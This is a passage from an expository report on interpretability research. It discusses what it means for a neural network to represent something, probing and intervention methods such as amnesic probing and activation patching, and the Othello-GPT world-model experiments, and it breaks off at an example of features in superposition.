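$H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$, the average uncertainty about its value, and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Take 100 words, half of them nouns and half verbs, so that the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 1 bit. A hidden unit is active for 45 of the nouns and 5 of the verbs. If it is active, the word is a noun nine times out of ten, and if it is inactive, the word is a verb nine times out of ten. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

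$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the unit carries about 0.53 bits of information about part of speech. A unit that was active for 25 nouns and 25 verbs would carry none.

This conception is enough for much of computer science. Engineers can ask whether a layer keeps the information a task needs and discards the rest, without arguing over whether the layer "really" represents anything. But this conception cannot account for error. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image and reaching left for an object on the right. This person's visual system still carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Likewise, the hidden unit would still carry 0.53 bits if it were active for 5 nouns and 45 verbs instead.

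Carrying information is also too common to determine whether a state is a representation or what it represents. Green leaves carry information about past sunlight, and because mutual information is symmetric, fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. They carry information about edges in the image, object boundaries and surface texture, and mutual information doesn't determine which of these the cells represent.

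The format of information decides whether a system can use it. For a sum such as 36 + 59, let $x_1$ be 1 if the first number is odd and 0 if it is even, and let $x_2$ do the same for the second. The total is odd when exactly one of them is 1, so the pair settles the matter completely. A linear probe, however, can only weight the two values, add them and compare the result with a threshold, and no choice of weights gets more than three of the four combinations right. One more layer could compute

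$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + \max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

which is 1 when the total is odd and 0 when it is even, and a linear probe can read that easily. The extra layer added no information about the input, and no layer can, since it works only with what earlier layers pass on. It made the information easier to use. A researcher who cares only about the amount of information therefore can't explain what a network's intermediate layers achieve, and one who cares about usability can.

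Usefulness depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find its way through, but it helps if the rat wants to climb out. A task also lets us count some responses as mistakes. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. Judged by information alone, it correctly represents "face or outlet", but if its task is to recognise other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. The researcher has to decide what the task is and which decoders are realistic, and two researchers who decide differently can't settle the disagreement at this level. The information may also be perfectly readable but have no effect on what the system does.

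If representing requires actual use, the state must affect later processing. The researcher's explanation of BERT's mistake needs a representation in this sense. This sense also separates two faults that look alike from outside, because the state can have the wrong value or later processing can misuse the right one. Baker and colleagues classify the prism glasses case as misuse, because usable information about the object's position reaches the brain but leads to the wrong movement. The user is whatever process takes in the state and performs the task, usually the later layers in a transformer, so "use" does not imply a little reader inside the system.

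Showing that a system uses a state requires experiments that alter the state, and even then what the state represents can remain unclear. Neuroscientists have known for decades that cells in a frog's brain respond to small dark moving spots and drive its strike at prey, yet they and philosophers still disagree about whether those cells represent food or small moving objects. Requiring use would also exclude states that become useful only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone learned by sound before knowing the language.

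Baker and colleagues don't rank the three conceptions, and the weaker ones are enough for some purposes. A company that trains a probe to monitor a model needs information that the probe can read, whether or not the model uses it. But it is a mistake to take evidence for one conception and draw conclusions that require another. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster how they thought about representations and how they used the word in print. Some thought of representations in terms of use but applied the word in print on the basis of usability, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the common habit of finding that a property is decodable and then writing as if the network relies on it.

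### Yetman, Harding and Shea

Yetman's narrower definition consists of four conditions. An internal state $R$ of a system $S$ represents a feature $z$ if:

- *Information*: $R$ carries information about $z$.
- *Exploitability*: $S$ can exploit that information.
- *Behaviour*: exploiting it enables $S$ to behave robustly in ways related to $z$.
- *Role*: $R$ plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

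Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. A state that meets all four conditions is a representation. Yetman leaves open whether a state could fail one and still qualify.

A street map of Toronto meets these conditions. It carries information about the streets, a driver can use that information to steer, and the map helps the driver reach many destinations from many starting points by affecting which way the driver turns. If the driver could only use the map to mop up spilled milk, the information would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink because nothing the driver does is related to ink.

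This answers Ramsey only in part. Whatever a network computes about its input has to pass through its layers, so almost any layer the network needs will probably meet the conditions for representing *something*. The conditions do more to limit what a state represents. To claim that a layer represents part of speech, a researcher must show that the network behaves in ways related to part of speech and that this layer contributes to them.

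Harding had earlier proposed three criteria: the activations bear information about a property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and it is possible in principle for an activation to misrepresent the property. She tests for information with probes. If a probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy loss, is $L$, then

$$I(Z,h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

where $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations. In the earlier example, a probe that gives "noun" a probability of 0.9 when the unit is active, and 0.1 when it isn't, has a loss of 0.47 bits. This proves that the unit carries at least 0.53 bits. A worse probe would prove less, but no probe can show by failing that the information is absent.

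For Harding, a state represents a property relative to a task. Yetman thinks this makes representations explain too little, because a map that helps someone drive from Union Station to the Eaton Centre should also explain how they can drive between any two other places in the city. But Harding's choice suits experiments, since any experiment tests a network on a particular set of inputs.

Both draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory. As Harding summarises it, a component represents a property if it carries information about the property that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Training a network clearly seems to be learning, but language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and nobody may have trained a model specifically for the task a researcher wants to explain,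 such as addition.

Shea holds that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman rejects this link. If a driver lines up a map's compass rose the wrong way round, the map will lead to failure as reliably as it would otherwise lead to success, but it is still a map. A mostly wrong map can also work if the highways are right and the driver keeps to them. Yetman therefore requires robust behaviour rather than success, and drops Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, because a representation's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure.

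The example is persuasive about maps because mapmakers and other drivers agree on what the lines stand for, so a map keeps its content when one driver misreads it. There is no such agreement about a network's state. Suppose that later layers always treated BERT's noun-tracking unit as a sign of a verb. The unit could represent nouns and be misused by the later layers, or it could represent verbs and usually be wrong. Shea can appeal to the behaviour that training rewarded to decide between these. Yetman's conditions establish that the unit represents part of speech but not which value means "noun". Yetman acknowledges that the paper doesn't explain how content is determined, and leaving that question aside makes it easier to drop success as a condition for representation.

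### Two meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers talk about features more often than about vehicles and contents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations and calls the notion "central yet elusive". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people use the word both for an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* starts from the second use, in which fur and feathers are features that an image classifier might detect.

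Because "feature" can mean either what is represented or the vehicle that carries the representation, researchers can seem to disagree when they don't. One researcher finds no neuron that responds to French text and reports that a model has no feature for French. Another finds a direction spread over hundreds of neurons and reports that it has one. They may agree that the model represents French and differ only about the vehicle. "These two models share a feature" could also mean that both represent grammatical number or that they have matching activation patterns, and neither claim implies the other.

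Vehicles and contents also don't correspond one to one. One activation vector can carry information about both the number of a noun and the structure of the whole sentence. Harding warns that an experimenter who tries to remove the first may damage the second as well, and then attribute a change in the output to the wrong one. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that researchers should allow for several kinds of vehicle in one network, organised in several formats. Contents vary too. Williams and colleagues note that a network might represent Paris, or the whole fact that Paris is the capital of France, and they ask how it could build the second from the first. The term "feature" covers both kinds of content, which tends to obscure this question.

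This report uses "feature" for the vehicle.

### A city or the contexts of its name

When two properties usually occur together, it is hard to tell which one a state represents. A probe trained on ordinary natural-language inference data to detect whether one sentence follows from another could succeed on a state that tracks only the words they share. Testing the probe on the HANS sentences would reveal this.

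Such a test is harder to design when one candidate is a thing in the world and the other is a pattern in text. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' activations. The models may represent where Paris is, or, because writers tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts, the activations might only reflect patterns in those contexts that resemble a map.

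Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines whether a structural correspondence is enough to make internal states represent things in the world. A structural correspondence exists when internal states can be paired with things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For example, the vectors for Paris and Brussels might be closer to each other than to the vector for Moscow, just as the cities are. With enough freedom to choose the pairing and the relation, anyone can find such a correspondence between almost any two complicated things.

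Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. The standard example is place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the brain runs this network of cells in advance to find the shortest way to a goal, so its success depends on how well the connections between cells match the distances between places. Decoding a map from a language model does not show that the model meets this requirement, because the match could be a coincidence, or the model could be exploiting a different correspondence, between its states and patterns of words.

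Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn what the words mean. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who talk by telegraph, and a clever octopus that taps the cable. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the signal to one. One reply is that the octopus is connected to coconuts indirectly, through the islanders' messages. Williams sees a serious obstacle to this reply, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

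*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some language models, particularly those tuned on human ratings, have the connection to the world that representation requires. Such tuning gives a model tasks in which success depends on more than text. For example, a rater who marks down an answer that puts Paris in Germany does so ultimately because Paris is in France. Williams also thinks text-trained models may represent the world, but holds that one must first show that they perform tasks of the right sort, because predicting the next word looks like a task about words. This argument has less force against models that also learn from images.

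Some of this can be tested. Two towns on either side of a closed border may be close together but rarely appear in the same texts. If a model's states place them side by side, and altering those states changes its answers about distance, then location explains its behaviour better than shared contexts do. A sceptic could reply that "contexts" includes every sentence that gives a town's coordinates, but then the textual hypothesis fits every possible result, and the remaining dispute is about what reference is. Harding avoids that dispute by specifying the task herself, and adds that even resolving it wouldn't establish which features of the world a given model represents.

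### Objections to talk of representation

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) describes the philosopher Frances Egan's view that attributions of content are theorists' posits, not descriptions of something inside the state. On this view, the network multiplies numbers, and "it took the word for a verb" is a helpful gloss on the arithmetic. Harding acknowledges the harsher possibility that representational explanations of networks are false, and that only the arithmetic and the overall input-output relation are real.

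Baker and colleagues reply that scientists use several notions of representation for different jobs, so it is more useful to ask whether the network has the structure a given explanation attributes to it than to ask which notion is the real one. This does not refute Egan's view, but it limits what follows from it, because some glosses make better predictions than others. If the gloss on BERT is right, changing the state from its usual value for verbs to its usual value for nouns should make BERT accept the sentence about waltzes. A gloss about the word's length would make a different prediction. The harsher view would gain support if such predictions kept failing.

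Wu's own objection is that every major theory explains representation with concepts that apply only to systems that already represent, so none can explain how a physical system first came to do so. For example, Fred Dretske argued that a state which merely indicates something becomes a representation when the system learns to respond to it. Wu replies that a system that can learn this must already have much of the organisation Dretske set out to explain. Wu doesn't claim that the theories are wrong about anything else, and offers no replacement. The objection also concerns a demanding kind of representation, which requires that the system's operations be sensitive to what the state is about and that the system's own organisation, not just an observer, make some states count as errors.

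Yetman's conditions are open to a version of this charge, because Yetman explains "exploitable" by saying that the system's behaviour can depend on the state "in a content-relevant way", which uses the idea of content to define representation. In practice, a researcher can avoid this circularity by changing the state from the value that usually accompanies nouns to the one that usually accompanies verbs, and checking whether the output becomes the one that the task's scoring rule would reward for a verb. This test can be described without mentioning content. It doesn't explain how representation first arises, but a claim about a trained network doesn't depend on that explanation, much as one can identify a heart without knowing how hearts evolved. Networks may also be convenient for studying how representation arises, since their weights start out random and researchers can save copies throughout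 training and test each one.

The last objection is that language models don't need representations, because they could produce their answers by looking up and recombining stored text. Yetman replies with experiments in which stored text shouldn't help. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples pairing three-number colour codes with colour names. The examples came from one part of the spectrum and the test codes from another. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the whole colour space, so that the codes had the wrong names but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%. Remembered pairs of codes and names would not explain that, though a score of about a third suggests that the model's grasp of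 the structure was rough.

A defender of lookup can say that the model retrieves approximate matches. A translation program that has stored "kitten" might translate the new word "kitty" as *chaton* because the two share the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "tt". Yetman answers that the program is then comparing words by their letter pairs, so it must represent letter pairs. This reply is fair, but it narrows the disagreement. Both sides can accept that a model sorts new inputs by their resemblance to old ones and still disagree about whether that resemblance is in spelling, meaning or something else.

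Success on new inputs doesn't settle this either, since different processes can produce the same result. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who collects her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have used a map, or she may have turned right at every junction in a town where that happens to work. To find out, one would have to change the map and see whether she ended up somewhere else. Researchers have done the equivalent with Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

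## How can one show that a network uses the information it encodes?

If Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, it must do so in its activations. Researchers first tried to decode the board from the activations, then altered the board state represented there to see whether the network's predictions would change.

### Reading activations with a probe

The usual tool for decoding is a probe. A researcher runs the network on many labelled inputs, saves the activation vector at one layer each time, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. The network's own weights stay fixed. What counts is the classifier's accuracy on inputs that it did not see in training. The simplest classifier is linear:

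$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

For each possible label it computes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used such probes to study the distinction between grammatical and likely sentences, which a model's outputs blur. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, so a model of what people write should assign it a fairly high probability. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from books and a standard linguistic corpus, and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested the probes on sentences other researchers had compiled to test grammar.

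The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than the models' own sentence probabilities did. Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. In Chinese the figures were 67% and 58%. The probes did worse than the probabilities at choosing the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, which suggests that they track something closer to grammar than to plausibility. But these experiments read the activations without altering them, so the models might encode grammaticality without using it to generate text.

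### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe has its own weights and may use them to learn the task. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech. The activation vector for "table" nearly always reveals that the word is "table", so the probe could memorise the usual part of speech for each word. Since most words have one usual part of speech, it would score well even if the network represented nothing about grammar.

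Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Nothing about language explains these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the real accuracy and the accuracy on random labels the probe's *selectivity*. These are some of their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, in per cent:

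| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points at memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

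*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the measure seemed to give the wrong answer. Its method, which prompts the model for labels, scored 74% on random labels and 94% on real ones, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper argues that the random labels depend on which word is present, which the activations do encode, so success on a control task isn't due to the probe alone.

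These objections weaken selectivity as a measure, but the worry behind it remains. In the earlier example of odd and even sums, a probe with one hidden layer could do the missing step itself, so its success would not show that the network had done it. But the network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to read something that a linear probe misses. Researchers should therefore use the strongest probe available to measure how much information a layer carries, but a weak one to find out what the network has already worked out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still teaches Hewitt and Liang's subtraction, but concludes from a low result only that nobody can tell whether the probe exploited something irrelevant.

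### Removing the information

Even a perfectly selective probe would leave open whether the network does anything with what the probe reads. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed one way to find out, *amnesic probing*, which deletes a property from the activations. They train a linear probe for the property and find the direction $w$, of length 1, along which it separates the labels. Then they remove that direction from every activation vector:

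$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $h$ is $(3, 4)$ and $w$ is $(1, 0)$, removing the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves $(0, 4)$, and the probe can no longer distinguish this vector from any other whose second entry was 4. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers repeat the step until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the modified vectors.

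"Amnesic Probing" tested whether BERT uses a property by removing the directions that linearly encode it. In one version of the experiment, BERT could see the words it had to output and normally got about 94% of them right. Removing part of speech lowered its accuracy to about 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to about 90%, so most of the drop was due to which directions were removed. But removing information about where phrases begin and end hardly changed accuracy, although probes had decoded this information well above chance. How well probes could decode a property therefore did not predict how much BERT relied on it.

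Accuracy may stay the same even if the network uses the property, because the projection removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may still recover the property from a nonlinear pattern. A fall in accuracy can also mislead, because the projection may have removed other useful information. Deleting a property such as part of speech can mean removing hundreds of BERT's 768 directions, along with part of everything that correlates with it, such as a word's position in the sentence. Removing random directions is an imperfect control because they are less likely to carry useful information. LEACE, a method from 2023, reduces this unintended loss by making the smallest change to the activations that prevents every linear probe from detecting the property, but it can't separate two properties that always occur together.

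### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. The replacement comes from the *source run*, in which the same network processes a different input. The run that the researcher alters is the *target run*.

Suppose a researcher thinks that one component of a language model, at the position of the equals sign, supplies the last digit of a sum. The target prompt is "36 + 59 =", which the model completes with 95, and the source prompt is "41 + 27 =", which it completes with 68. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and saves the component's output at the equals sign. Then they run the model on the target prompt, replace the component's output at the equals sign with the saved one, and let the later layers run as usual.

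If the component plays no part, the answer stays at 95. If it carries the whole total, the answer should become 68. If it carries only the last digit, and later layers combine that digit with a rough estimate of the total from elsewhere in the network, the model should answer 98. An answer of 98 would be the most informative result, because it is wrong for both sums and follows only from the researcher's hypothesis.

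A single success could still have another cause, because the patch also transfers everything else the component encodes, such as the size of the first number. The researcher can check this by varying the source. The sums 12 + 26 and 15 + 33 also end in 8, so they should produce 98 too, while 14 + 61 ends in 5 and should leave the answer at 95. The size of the patch also matters. After the last layer, the output depends only on the residual stream at the equals sign, so overwriting all of it would always produce 68 and the researcher would learn nothing about last digits.

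A patch often has only a partial effect. Suppose the model's score for "98" is 5 below its score for "95" before the patch and 1 below it afterwards. The model still answers "95", but the patch has closed most of the gap, so the component probably supplies part of the information and other components supply the rest.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines patching with probes. It trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will make a patch succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early an activation came. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control whose labels are shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26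 for another on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison follows Hewitt and Liang's idea, but its control is better chosen because it targets the particular shortcut available to these probes.

### Networks that repair themselves

Patches and deletions can also fail because other parts of the network compensate. Suppose component A normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component adds 2 whenever that score is still zero. Removing A then lowers the score by only 1, and a researcher who looks just at the output will think A is unimportant.

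In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind reported this kind of compensation in a language model and named it the Hydra effect. When they disabled one attention layer, another layer partly compensated for the loss. Some networks learn to cope with missing parts because their developers switch off random units during training, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in models trained without that method.

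To measure what A contributes directly, a researcher can remove it while holding the later components at their values from the normal run. In the example, the score would then fall by the full 3. Alternatively, the researcher can repeat an edit at several layers so that later layers are less likely to undo it, as was necessary for Othello-GPT. Both remedies make the experiment less like the network's ordinary operation.

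### The board inside Othello-GPT

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are full, but it takes some work to figure out who owns each one.

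In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and the input did not indicate that the squares form a grid. They trained one copy on about 140,000 championship games, holding back a fifth for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible first moves and trained a further copy without any game that opened with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

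They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7% on the network trained on random games, but never below 25% on an untrained network. This shows that the probe can't work out the board from just any scrambled record of the moves. But the trained network might only have arranged the moves in a form that lets the probe compute the board, without computing the board itself.

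So Li and colleagues edited the board. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported a black one. The method is the same gradient descent that trains a probe, except that it changes the activations $x$ and leaves the probe alone:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board they want, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output $p(x)$ is from it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. In one example, they changed a disc at the fifth layer, but according to the probe, the next layer changed it back. The change lasted only when they repeated the edit at later layers. They had expected to need several edits, because later layers can also use activations that the first edit didn't change.

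If the network uses the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues counted the legal moves it missed plus the illegal ones it included. It averaged 0.12 mistakes over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 for a network they had not edited. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the average was 0.06. Training could not have included those positions, so memorised games are a poor explanation of the result.

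They used the same edits to make saliency maps over the board, measuring how much changing each square lowered the probability of a given move. These maps showed two patterns that a map over the list of moves could not have shown. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if expert players choose moves for strategic reasons.

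The nonlinear probe remained a weakness until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right at its best layer, slightly more than the nonlinear probe for colours. A linear probe for colours got about 75%.

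The odd-and-even example explains the difference. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Colour therefore depends on ownership and turn just as whether a total is odd depends on whether each of two numbers is odd, and a linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way. The network doesn't need colours anyway, because the rules are the same for both sides.

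Editing also became simple. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. The network then made an average of 0.10 mistakes, about as few as with Li and colleagues' method. When the edit erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02. Again they had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still read what earlier ones wrote before the edit, or that the Hydra effect may be the cause.

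*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that this work resolved the worry about the probe. That seems right, because working out the board from the moves is a nonlinear problem, which a linear probe can't solve alone. The episode also shows how much probe results depend on the researcher's choice of labels. With the labels "black" and "white", the network seemed to encode the board in a complicated way, and a researcher who had tried only linear probes might have concluded that it didn't encode the board at all.

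Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models of different designs on the game and report that the models learned very similar board features. They claim considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier work, though similar features mainly show that the finding holds for more than one network. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on more than one version of the rules. Directions from a probe for the classic game could edit the board in a variant about as accurately as directions from the variant's own probe, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. The networks seem to use much the same board for both games.

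### One procedure or many local rules?

None of these experiments shows how the network computes who owns each square. A person would go through the game move by move and turn over the trapped discs each time. A transformer can't do this directly. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so a board computed at one layer can only be updated for the next move at a higher layer. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight.

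Researchers who examined the network's neurons in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on many separate rules. One neuron in an early layer roughly implements the rule that if someone has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as the opponent's. The rule applies only to those squares, and other neurons handle the same pattern elsewhere. It is sometimes wrong, because one of the discs may belong to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the mistake.

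The network seems to choose moves in a similar way. For about three-quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, a neuron in the later layers detected the pattern almost perfectly, either alone or along with other patterns for the same move. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact general procedure, but they did not need one to explain what they saw.

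Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network doesn't rely only on the board to find legal moves. From about halfway through a game, it often settled on the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became correct. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in these late positions, the predicted moves still changed to match the edited board, with 0.11 mistakes on average compared with 1.99 without the edit. So the network still uses the board late in a game, perhaps to refine a first guess.

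The editing experiments concern what the network represents and uses, while the local rules found in its neurons concern how it computes the board state. People often present the local rules as a refutation of the board representation, but a network can compute the right board state through many special cases. The local rules do count against the further idea that the network has learned Othello's rules in the general form a person would state.

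### Does the board help with anything else?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test. They argue that a network that has learned the structure behind its data should use that structure when it learns a new task from a few examples. For Othello, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample, and examined its predictions on the rest. They repeated this with many random labellings to check whether the network gave the same label to different games that led to the same board, and whether it treated different boards differently.

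On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the same boards and 0.62 for different ones, while one without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the four other kinds of network, training on Othello improved the score for the same boards and worsened it for different ones. All of them had learned to predict legal moves about 90% of the time or better.

Vafa and colleagues think the networks had instead learned "enough of" the board for the task they were trained on. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the networks were more likely to confuse those boards than others. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

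The test treats two boards that differ by one disc as unrelated, whereas a network that represents each square separately would naturally give them similar labels. A network can therefore score low at distinguishing boards and still have an accurate internal board. Still, networks with better scores also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them on questions about the board, such as who has more discs, so the scores measure something of practical importance.

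Their main example comes from astronomy. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, then used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly gave answers from which the same program recovered Newton's law.

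Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each one a separate token, so at the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear probe recovered coordinates from the token vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and its reconstruction of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network can't accurately compute the distance between bodies or the force that depends on it.

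Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They report that when the network had access to a long stretch of an orbit, it learned to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the force. Newton's equations need only two recent positions when the time step is short. These findings make it hard to read Vafa and colleagues' result as a limit on transformers in general. They also support Vafa and colleagues' basic point, because networks can predict the same orbits by different methods, and the researchers had to choose the restriction that produced the Newtonian one.

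The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose legal moves has held up well, since two groups found it with different probes and editing methods. Broader claims have less support. Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that this work supported the conclusion that language models build world models, and he linked such models to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the experiments show that the network learned a representation and uses it in prediction, and that calling this a world model adds no evidence for anything more. "Understanding" is an acceptable word if it means only that ability within Othello. If it means that the network could apply its knowledge of the board to a new question, that has to be tested on one, and Vafa and colleagues' networks mostly did poorly on such tests.

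## Can a network's concepts be found without naming them in advance?

Linear probes missed much of the board in Othello-GPT until somebody thought of labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only properties a researcher has already thought of. These tend to be categories that people find natural, such as nouns or cities, but a network may rely on others that have no name. Davies and Khakzar therefore distinguish methods that test for a concept chosen beforehand from methods that discover concepts in the activations.

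One way to discover concepts is to study single neurons. A researcher runs the network on many texts or images, collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and looks for what they have in common. This would work well if neurons resembled the "gnostic cells" that neuroscientists once imagined, each firing only for one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. Some artificial neurons come close. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that found neurons with a clear meaning and changed a network's behaviour by altering them. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a neuron's selectivity is sometimes a poor indicator of how much the network needs it. Similarly, neuroscientists could still decode the details of a task from the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that was selective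 for them. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis to be tested.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network has to keep track of three topics: cooking, chess and tax law. It could give each topic its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

$$\text{cooking} = (1,\,0), \quad \text{chess} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad \text{tax law} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

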